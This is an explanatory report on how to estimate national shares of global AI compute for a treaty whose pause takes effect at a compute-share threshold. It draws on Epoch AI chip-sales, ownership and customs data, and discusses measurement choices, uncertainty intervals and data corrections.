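# Measuring national shares of global AI compute for a treaty threshold

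## What a compute-share threshold has to measure

A conditional pause on frontier AI is an agreement in which states promise to stop developing the most capable AI systems, but only once enough other states promise the same. Treaty drafters can define "enough" as a number of ratifications or as a share of some world total. The Paris Agreement on climate change used both, and could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together responsible for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. For AI, the obvious total is AI compute, the combined computing capacity of the chips built to train and run AI systems. The pause would begin when participants hold a share T of the world's AI compute, say 70% or 80%.

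The argument for making a pause conditional on others joining is that whoever stops alone may lose the race. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that even supporters of a slowdown inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accept that no single laboratory can risk going first. PauseAI, a campaign group, argues the same about countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A compute share is one way to measure how much capacity stays outside the agreement.

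No published proposal appears to use a share of global compute to decide when a treaty takes effect, although this is hard to confirm. The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council member states, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty co-written by Andrea Miotti, would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Other designs depend on particular states. Under Plan A, described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and pause in 2035. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the United States pauses first and may lift the pause if other countries do not follow. The most similar idea is a pledge discussed in *Could Frontier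 AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which binds its signers only if a certain number of employees at each leading laboratory sign.

"Threshold" also has a much more common meaning in this literature, the size of a single training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those above 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) and *The Closing Window* (2026) use the word in the same way. A run's size is an amount of work, whereas AI compute is a rate of work. Sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, at their full rated speed for 16-bit numbers, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, while a million would need about 17 minutes. A share threshold can therefore leave a great deal of absolute capacity outside the treaty. If the world had ten million H100s and participants held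 90% of them, the remaining million could still reach the 10^24 limit in about 17 minutes.

### The share and its two unknowns

Let A be the compute of the participants and B the compute of everyone else. The share is

S = A / (A + B)

and the pause begins when S reaches T. The same condition can be written A / B ≥ T / (1 − T), so a threshold of 80% means that participants must hold four times as much compute as non-participants. Only the ratio matters. If an estimator overstates every chip in the world by a fifth, S does not move at all.

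Errors that affect only one group's compute change the estimated share. If participants hold 80 units and others appear to hold 20, the participants' estimated share is 80%, but if the others really hold 30, the true share is 73%. For small errors, the error in the share S is roughly S × (1 − S) times the difference between the percentage errors in participants' and others' compute. At a share of 80%, S × (1 − S) is 0.16, so undercounting the others' compute by 10% raises the estimated share by about 1.6 percentage points. At 50%, the same undercount raises it by about 2.5 points.

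B is harder to measure because non-participants owe the agreement no reports and admit no inspectors, and some have a reason to mislead. A state that wants its rivals to pause while it continues benefits from hiding chips, since a smaller B makes S look larger and starts the pause sooner. A state that wants no pause could exaggerate its chip count instead.

A is also hard to establish in time. The draft compute-cap treaty obliges its parties to report the amount and locations of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, but a duty of that sort begins when a treaty enters into force, and a compute-share trigger needs the figures before then. Drafters could get round this by requiring each state to declare its compute when it joins and to let inspectors check the declaration at once, but they could do nothing similar for B.

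### Which chips, and in what unit

An AI chip is a processor designed for AI work. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's, and custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Scher and colleagues also include hardware that its owners could repurpose for AI. They leave the precise definition to an annex and acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They propose regulating any cluster above a certain capacity, whatever its chips are called. That works for finding large clusters, but calculating a world total still requires a list of which chips to count.

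The most detailed public list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales and chip ownership. It covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which Epoch judges to account for the large majority of global AI compute. Leaving out the smaller designers distorts a share only if their chips are split between participants and non-participants in different proportions from those of the five. If they sell mostly to non-participants, for example, the omission makes B too small and S too large.

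Estimators convert chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), because a simple count would give an old processor the same weight as a new one. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Estimators divide each chip type's rated operations per second by the H100's, multiply by the number of chips of that type, and add up the results. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rating, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

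A chip has several speed ratings, which complicates measurement. Processors can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rating because it believes that major laboratories now train in 8 bits and that 8-bit inference (running a finished model) is widespread. For chips that do not support 8-bit work, it uses the 16-bit rating. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The compute-cap treaty counts 32-bit operations, but for training runs rather than chips.

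The choice between a 16-bit and an 8-bit definition of H100e usually makes no difference, because most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long. It matters for chips that don't. For example, a hypothetical processor that performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no 8-bit mode counts as 800 / 989, or 0.81 H100e, under the 16-bit definition. Under the 8-bit definition, its 16-bit speed is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed, which is about twice 989 trillion, so it counts as 0.40 H100e. If participants owned 700,000 H100s and non-participants owned 500,000 of these processors, the participants' share would be 63% under the 16-bit definition and 78% under the 8-bit definition. A 70% threshold would be met only under the 8-bit definition.

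Scher and colleagues also allow a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores 15,824 at both 16 and 8 bits, and the invented chip stays at 0.81 H100e. But a laboratory that trains in 8 bits would get from the invented chip at most about half of an H100's usual gain from shorter numbers, so 0.40 is a more accurate rating for that laboratory. The drafters have to choose a rating, and they should do so before anyone knows whom the choice favours. Whichever they pick will describe the chip's performance on paper, while its speed in practice also depends on things like memory.

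### Stock, flow and chips in boxes

The stock is all the compute that exists on a given date, and the flow is what buyers add during a period. Sales figures measure the flow. Adding up past flows and subtracting the chips that have failed or been retired gives the stock.

The stock of compute is the natural quantity for S because an outsider could train a model with it, but the flow of new purchases determines how S changes. Suppose participants hold 80 of the 100 units in the stock, and over the next year they buy 60 units while others buy 40. The participants' share falls from 80% to 70%, although no state has left and the participants bought more than everyone else. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that compute keeps growing even while every party complies with a pause. A treaty would therefore need to specify when S is measured and what happens if it later drops below T.

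Epoch AI does not explicitly deduct retired chips. It argues that sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever. That is reasonable now, but the argument would weaken if a pause, or the prospect of one, slowed new purchases and the stock aged.

Some chips counted as sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's ownership figures come mainly from the revenue that chip companies record when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the chips' final user. Installation can take weeks or months more. If the delay is the same on both sides of the formula, the share hardly changes. But if participants have plenty of electricity while non-participants are waiting for power connections, counting sold chips makes B too large and the share too low.

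### Whose chip is it?

Imagine an AI chip in a data center in Malaysia. A US cloud company owns it, and a Chinese laboratory rents it to train models. By location the chip is Malaysian, by ownership it is American, and by use it is Chinese. Which side of the formula it falls on depends both on the method and on who has joined:

| States that have joined | By location | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
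| United States only | B | A | B |
| United States and Malaysia | A | A | B |
| United States and China | B | A | A |
| China and Malaysia | A | B | A |

The location of a single chip has a negligible effect on the treaty participants' share of global compute, but the location of a whole data center can matter. Suppose a data center holds 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), and that elsewhere participants have 700,000 H100e and non-participants have 200,000. The participants' share is 80% if the data center is in country A, a participant, and 70% if it is in country B, a non-participant.

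The best public data are on ownership. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the chip in Malaysia would count as American. Its "China" category consists of purchases by companies based in mainland China, with a separate estimate for smuggled chips, and leaves out any capacity those companies rent abroad. As of early 2026, the project did not cover where chips are located. It applies no strict legal test of ownership, and some data centers belong to joint ventures. A significant minority of compute belongs to "other" owners whose nationality an estimator would have to guess.

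Counting compute by who uses it comes closest to measuring what a pause is meant to stop, since OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the compute they use. It is also the least stable basis, because a Chinese laboratory could let its contract lapse in March and rent in another country in April, and China's share would change each time. Rental contracts are also private.

Counting chips by location suits inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose to find AI compute through declarations and visits, with inspectors counting the chips in each data center and cameras checking that they stay there. Counting by location also works for the Chinese laboratory renting in Malaysia, provided Malaysia has joined and enforces the pause on everyone who rents computers on its soil. The laboratory's work there then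 stops, so the chip belongs in A. If Malaysia would not enforce the pause on foreign tenants, counting by location overstates what the pause covers. Location is probably the right basis for a treaty, with an explicit duty on host states to enforce the pause on their tenants, but most of the available numbers are not based on it.

Every country has to use whichever method the drafters choose. If Malaysia reports by location and the United States by ownership, a US-owned chip in Malaysia is counted twice in A. A published national share means little unless readers know which of the three methods it uses.

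### What a 90% interval promises

None of these quantities is known exactly. Estimators usually give a central value and a 90% interval, a range that in their judgement has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI produces its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as the number of chips sold or one company's share of them, computes the result, and repeats this many times. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. In most of its intervals for chip sales, the upper end is about twice the lower end, so each end is within a factor of roughly 1.5 of the middle.

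Even if the estimator's judgement is sound, about one in ten of these 90% intervals will miss the true value, half of them too high and half too low. So when the lower end of the interval for S equals T, the estimator is giving a 95% chance that participants have reached the threshold, and a rule for declaring it crossed must specify whether that is enough. The 95% depends on the model, because the interval reflects only the uncertainties the estimator included. It does not widen if the list omits a chip designer or a chip is assigned to the wrong country. Epoch AI gives no interval for figures it has no probabilistic model for, and it warns readers not to take a missing interval as a sign of confidence.

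The uncertainty in S also depends on whether the errors in A and B are linked, so the intervals for A and B alone don't determine the interval for S. Suppose A = 80 and B = 20, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. If both estimates rely on the same uncertain total of Nvidia sales, their errors will tend to go in the same direction, and if the errors are in the same proportion, the share stays at 80%. If the errors go in opposite directions, the share could be as low as 64% or as high as 90%.

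## Chip sales and company accounts

No government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so estimates of the world total start from company accounts. Listed companies report their revenue every quarter, and dividing a company's AI chip revenue by the price of one chip gives a rough count of how many it sold. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, AMD, Google's supplier Broadcom, and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. For Amazon and Huawei it relies on other evidence.

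Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By the middle of the year, Epoch AI's estimate was about 20 million, with more than 10 million sold in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which lists releases up to 24 November 2026, quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace holds through 2026, buyers will add about 25 million H100e and the stock will reach about 45 million by the end of the year. Over half of the world's AI compute would then be less than a year old, and a country's share calculated in January could be well out of date by December.

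### From revenue to chips

The method is clearest for Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI proceeds in four steps:

1. Take the revenue. Nvidia reports its sales of "Compute", meaning GPUs plus some servers and software, separately from networking equipment. From February to October 2025 these sales came to $111.0 billion. Epoch AI's model counts roughly 95% to 99% of Compute revenue as hardware.
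2. Split the revenue by product. Nvidia publishes no full breakdown, but its executives describe the mix when they present results. They said, for example, that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, made up nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025.
3. Divide each product's revenue by its price. The prices come from news reports and analysts, and each one enters the model as a range. For the H100 and its close relative the H200, the range for 2025 is $22,000 to $30,000.
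4. Run the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation, and report the median with a 90% interval.

Price is a large source of error. Published prices for an H100 run from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some reports quote the bare chip and others include a share of the server's price. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so the number of chips sold per dollar of Compute revenue can vary.

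In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on sales estimates when he said that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately.) Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the model's shortfall of 460,000 Blackwells equals a little over 1 million H100e, or about 6% of the world total.

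The good match for the H100's generation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang's figure helped to set the model's prices and so can't also confirm them. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The corrected model estimated more H100s and H200s than Huang had announced, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been. This was a sensible use of the best number available.

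### One AMD quarter

AMD's accounts are less helpful than Nvidia's because its "data center" revenue combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors, and for most quarters AMD does not publish the split. In the third quarter of 2025 the combined figure was $4.34 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips brought in 40% to 53% of it, or $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, and that the new MI350 series accounted for most of that.

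The exact product mix is in Epoch AI's code. This example assumes three quarters of the Instinct revenue came from the MI350X, at Epoch AI's price of $22,000 to $25,000, and one quarter from the older MI325X, at $10,000 to $20,000. The low column below combines the lowest revenue with the highest prices, and the high column does the reverse.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instinct revenue | $1.70bn | $2.05bn | $2.40bn |
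| MI350X revenue | $1.28bn | $1.54bn | $1.80bn |
| MI350X price | $25,000 | $23,500 | $22,000 |
| MI350X chips | 51,000 | 65,000 | 82,000 |
| MI325X revenue | $0.43bn | $0.51bn | $0.60bn |
| MI325X price | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| MI325X chips | 21,000 | 34,000 | 60,000 |
| All chips | 72,000 | 100,000 | 142,000 |

The high total is about twice the low one. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a narrower range, because revenue and both prices rarely reach their extremes together. With all three drawn uniformly from the ranges in the table, the 90% interval is roughly 82,000 to 123,000 chips. Epoch AI now draws AMD's prices from a bell-shaped distribution of ratios, and says this makes little difference.

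This simulation treats the product mix as certain. If the MI350X brought in only 60% of the revenue, the middle total would be about 107,000 chips, and the compute total would also change because each model has its own H100e rating. The revenue range is also uncertain, because Epoch AI gives $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion for the same quarter in the text beside its table. Using that range would lower the middle total by about 7%.

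### Google and Amazon

Google's TPUs have no market price, because until recently Google was their only buyer. Google designs them and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI therefore starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and said that custom processors made up about 65% of it, or $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of that.

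Epoch AI converts this sum into a number of chips by estimating what each TPU costs to make, including silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and adding Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom's gross margin is m, the price is the cost divided by (1 − m). The TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so Google pays about $10,000 if the margin is 50% and $14,300 if it is 65%. A billion dollars buys about 100,000 chips at the lower price and 70,000 at the higher. Broadcom has never published the margin, so Epoch AI infers it from what Broadcom executives have said on earnings calls.

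Assumptions about which TPUs were produced, and when, matter even more. In January 2026 Epoch AI consulted experts, revised its margins, and modelled faster switches to newer TPUs. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their combined compute rose by 36%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) later put Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Undoing the January revision would lower the central figure to about 2.9 million, below that interval.

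TPUs have since become a much larger part of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them, totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is half the compute of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025.

Amazon does not publish quarterly revenue for its Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's researchers are least confident in the Amazon estimates in *AI Chip Sales*. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that two data center sites Amazon built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It estimates that this was about half of all the Trainium2s in the world, and gives a range of 2 million to 3 million for the total. One H100e is about 1.5 Trainium2s, so the total is about 1.3 million to 2 million H100e, with a central estimate of 1.7 million.

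In February 2026, Amazon said that "over 1.4 million" Trainium2 chips had landed. That is about 0.9 million H100e, well below the bottom of the range. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number in March. The earlier estimate had wrongly assumed that the two sites had 1.3 million chips at the end of 2025 and that they held half of Amazon's total. Epoch AI now puts them at about 1 million chips, which is over 70% of the total.

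The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, all American-owned, but it would have little effect on the share held by a treaty's participants. If participants including the United States appeared to hold 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e before the correction, their share would fall from 80% to 79.3%. Amazon's own number is still uncertain, since "landed" could mean delivered or running. The estimate also leaves out the newer Trainium3, because Amazon has given no volumes for it.

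### How many chips Huawei makes

If China stays outside the agreement, Huawei's Ascend chips are a large part of B, the compute of non-participants. Huawei does not publish how many it sells, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. Cambricon makes far fewer chips but discloses its sales better. Its 2025 annual report gives sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices and estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips, equivalent to some 29,000 H100e.

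Those analysts disagree about the number of Huawei Ascend chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 805,000, the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, and the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. These totals don't separate Huawei's weaker chip, the 910B, from its stronger one, the 910C. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910B is worth about 0.35 H100e and a 910C about 0.77. The last column of this table applies those ratings to each count.

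| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | no split | no split | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein's chip count is 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but its compute estimate is about 30% lower because it expects far fewer 910Cs, the stronger chip. Bloomberg also reported a low figure for the 910C, about 300,000.

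Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's estimate falls below this interval, and the Commerce Department's is far outside it. Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis because the firm specialises in semiconductors and publishes much more detail than the others. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China can produce entirely by itself, whereas Huawei had been importing silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from abroad. If so, the department's figure has a narrower scope, and an estimator can reasonably set it aside.

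Those reasons support the middle of the interval but not its width. Someone who gives Bernstein a one-in-five chance of being right must also see about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is below 450,000, but the published interval implies one in twenty. The interval mostly reflects uncertainty about the chips' rated speed and exact number, assuming SemiAnalysis is broadly right. A lower end of about 350,000 would be easier to defend.

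Epoch AI's median estimates for 2024 and 2025 put Chinese companies' total at about 1.1 million H100e, made up of about 400,000 H100e of legally bought Nvidia chips and about 710,000 H100e of Ascends. The total falls to just under 1 million with Bernstein's count for 2025. With the Commerce Department's count, it falls to roughly 0.7 million, and China's share of the world total drops from about 5.5% to about 3.5%. If China were the only country outside the treaty, participants would hold well over 80% of the world's compute on any of these counts. The disagreement would matter a great deal if the treaty set China its own compute limit.

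Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made. The H100e figures use rated speeds, which Epoch AI acknowledges may overstate the Ascend's performance in practice.

### Checking the count against components

Few factories can make the parts that AI chips need, so an estimator can check whether the industry had enough parts to build the estimated number of chips. A leading AI chip combines a logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC joins the two on a thin layer of silicon in a packaging process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, a shortage of this packaging was the main limit on output in late 2024 and early 2025.

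Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI uses the estimated number of each chip to calculate how much memory, packaging and logic silicon it would have needed, allowing for defective parts, and compares the results with estimates of world supply. It found that in 2025 the four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic silicon.

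The packaging and memory figures put a useful ceiling on the chip count. If the four companies used 90% of the supply, an estimate with a fifth more chips would have required 108% of it. The figures also give some protection against undercounting, because a large part of the capacity would be unlikely to go unused during a shortage. Logic silicon provides no comparable check, since the chip count could be several times too high and still fit within the supply.

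Trainium2 shows the value of packaging evidence. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated how TSMC was allocating its CoWoS capacity and used that to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. You et al. concluded that the forecast was too low, because the two Anthropic sites alone seemed to hold more chips than that. But if Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024, as Epoch AI now estimates, adding the bank's forecast gives 1.4 million, the number Amazon later announced. One success doesn't prove the method, and the forecast covered production rather than delivery. Still, the packaging evidence came closer to Amazon's figure than satellite images combined with a guess about Anthropic's share.

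The supply figures in this check are also estimates. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's output of its most advanced wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) were higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by 13% in the first and 6% in the second. Epoch AI also points out that errors in the chip sales estimates carry over into the figures for component use, so the comparison tests those estimates only if the supply figures come from another source. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* compares its annual totals with those of several outside analysts, including JP Morgan and TrendForce, and treats the annual totals as more reliable than the quarterly ones. The check covers only four companies and omits Huawei, the designer whose output analysts dispute most.

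### From chips to owners

To calculate national shares from a world total, someone has to assign the chips to owners. This is easy for custom chips, because Google owned all its TPUs up to the end of 2025 and Amazon owns its Trainiums. It is harder for Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia has thousands of customers and names few of them.

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have divided this revenue among companies. Bloomberg, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which is about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI then compares each company's share with its capital spending. Analysts had attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024 to Meta. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that Meta was putting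 a smaller part of its capital spending into Nvidia chips while expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

Large customers also pay less per chip, so their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction h of the market and receive a discount d, they get (1 − hd) / (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, this ratio is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI increases these customers' chip counts accordingly.

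Epoch AI uses more direct data where companies publish it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reports the electrical capacity of its data centers. From that, Epoch AI calculates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e installed at the end of 2025, with an interval of 758,000 to 805,000. A cross-check using the ratio of compute to power at another large site gives 734,000. Epoch AI says the two estimates agree, and for most purposes they do, but here too the interval is too narrow to cover the results of two reasonable methods.

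Many of these details don't matter for a treaty. If Epoch AI credits Microsoft with chips that belong to Meta, for example, the American total stays the same. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. CoreWeave and xAI add about 7 percentage points to the American share. The remaining share, up to 18%, belongs to "Other" owners, mostly smaller cloud companies, which Epoch AI does not break down by country. Nvidia has said that 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", projects that build up the computing capacity of countries other than the United States, and that the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

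On these figures, American companies own between 77% and 95% of the world's AI compute, depending on how many of the unidentified "Other" owners are American. The United States alone would therefore pass a 70% threshold based on ownership, and might pass an 80% one. No group of states could reach either threshold without the United States.

Epoch AI believes the chip designers missing from the dataset probably make less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Those it names, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras, are all American. If the missing chips made up 10% and all belonged to American companies, the lower figure of 77% would rise to about 79%. Chinese companies such as Baidu also design AI chips, and leaving those out makes that figure too high.

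These shares are based on who owns the chips. Epoch AI separately uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, and puts China's share at about 10% on that basis. Since 30 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) has also listed smuggled chips as their own category.

### The April 2026 correction

On 15 April 2026, nine days after launching its ownership dataset, Epoch AI announced a correction. Its researchers calculate the "Other" category by subtracting the known owners' chips from the total, but they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. The dataset therefore counted many of Oracle's chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5%.

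No chips had moved, and the company accounts were the same as before. Suppose that participants had held 77% of the inflated total of 21 million H100e, with every "Other" owner outside the agreement. After the correction they would hold 81% of 20 million, so correcting the spreadsheet would have been enough to start a pause with an 80% threshold. If the "Other" owners had been participants and only China had stayed out, the correction would have changed their share by less than half a percentage point.

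A Monte Carlo interval does not protect against this kind of mistake, because the simulation repeats the subtraction error in every run. Comparing the result with a second total exposes the error. Epoch AI's sales dataset had its own world total, and the correction brought the two into line. Treaty drafters could easily apply the same test by requiring that national figures add up to an independent count of chips sold before anyone declares a threshold crossed. They could also set a period for outside review of the calculation, since Epoch AI found this error within days of publication and the Trainium2 error within about three months.

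### Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad

Ownership data can understate how much compute a country's laboratories can use. In early 2026 American export rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centers outside China, and some reportedly do. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a customer of Oracle, but does not estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent in this way.

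Epoch AI's newest dataset, *AI Chip Users* (2026), estimates how much compute AI developers use, whoever owns it, from evidence such as their spending on compute and the power capacity available to them. The first release, dated 3 September 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI. It includes no Chinese developers, which Epoch AI attributes to its staff knowing the American industry better.

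Oracle's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much compute ByteDance could have rented from it. By Epoch AI's estimate, Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and about half of them went to a site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. ByteDance and all of Oracle's other customers had to share the remaining 250,000 or so, along with older chips. Even if ByteDance had rented all 250,000, they would amount to a little over 1% of world compute. But other cloud companies could also be renting to Chinese customers without anyone outside knowing.

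With a world total of 20 million H100e, every million that Chinese companies rent abroad adds five percentage points to China's share of AI compute by use. Chinese companies own about 1.1 million, or 5.5% of the total. If they rented the same amount abroad, China's share by use would be 11%, and the sales and ownership data do not rule this out.

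## Customs records and export licences

Company accounts show roughly how many AI chips exist and who bought them, but a treaty that counts compute by location also needs data on which country each chip went to. Most AI chips cross at least one border on the way to a data center, and each crossing requires a customs declaration. The declaration gives the goods' product code, value, quantity and weight, and the countries they came from and are going to. Governments publish totals from these declarations by product and trading partner, usually every month.

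Trade statistics are especially useful for estimating B, the compute of non-participants, because countries that sell to a non-participant still publish their export figures.

### What the product codes cover

Customs authorities classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit product codes to which each country can add its own digits. No six-digit code covers only AI chips. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers, including AI chips, phone processors and washing machine controllers. Servers that contain AI chips fall instead under the codes for data-processing machines, which also cover office computers.

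AI chips are a small part of these categories. World Trade Atlas, a website that analyses trade statistics, puts world exports in 2024 at $967.6 billion for integrated circuits and $586.0 billion for data-processing machines and their parts. Nvidia's Compute revenue for the nine months to October 2025 was $111 billion, about 7% of the two combined. A modest fall in sales of phones or laptops can therefore hide a large rise in sales of AI chips. Something like this happened in 2023, when laboratories were buying H100s in large numbers. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* shows world imports under code 854231 falling by 15% that year, from $356 billion to $304 billion, because the rest of the electronics industry was running down its stocks.

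The United States uses ten-digit codes, which are more precise. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, the economist Michael Waugh used a language model to identify the codes for products used to build and run AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, and their value had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports. This is good evidence that AI investment has changed American trade, but it doesn't give a chip count, because AI infrastructure includes much more than chips.

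Individual customs declarations can contain more detail than published totals, including company names and written descriptions of the goods. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

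Smugglers also lie about what they are shipping. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reported a second seizure in October, of 30 servers declared as electric components.

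These two cases also show that a shipment's value is a poor guide to the number of chips in it. Customs valued the June servers at 52.9 million ringgit, or about 730,000 each, and the October servers at about 50 million ringgit, or 1.7 million each. An estimator who applied either price per server to both shipments would miscount one of them by a factor of more than two.

Monthly totals are also noisy. A Federal Reserve (2026) series of world AI-related imports fell by 17% between January and February 2022, probably because February is short and included most of the Lunar New Year holiday. A treaty that used customs data would do better to measure annual flows than monthly ones.

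### Chips inside servers and chips in transit

Import totals can mislead even when every declaration is accurate. Suppose 1,000 AI chips leave Taiwan for a factory in Mexico, which builds them into servers. An American distributor imports the servers and sells them to a data center in Canada.

| Journey | Type of product code | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Mexico | Processors | $30 million |
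| Mexico to United States | Data-processing machines | $40 million |
| United States to Canada | Data-processing machines | $40 million |

An estimator who counts only processor imports would place all 1,000 chips in Mexico. One who adds up imports of processors and machines would find $110 million of goods spread over three countries, although the chips are worth only $30 million and are all in Canada.

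The remedy is to calculate, for each country, the chips it made plus the chips it imported minus the chips it exported, including those inside servers. The national figures should then add up to the number of chips produced worldwide. This requires good export data, which are hardest to get for countries with many re-exports (goods that leave a country in much the same state as they entered it). Malay Mail's *DoSM* (2026), a report on Malaysia's official trade statistics, put the country's re-exports at 366.8 billion ringgit in 2025, which was 22.8% of its exports and 25.1% more than in 2024.

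The largest importers of processors are a poor guide to where AI compute is. According to OEC, Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea together bought more than half of the world's processor imports in 2023. Hong Kong re-exports much of what it imports. The United States gets many of its AI chips inside finished servers, and Waugh identifies Mexico as a key partner for both American imports and exports of AI-related goods.

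### Epoch AI's estimate of where chips ended up

On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI published a dataset of AI chip imports meant to correct for these problems. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

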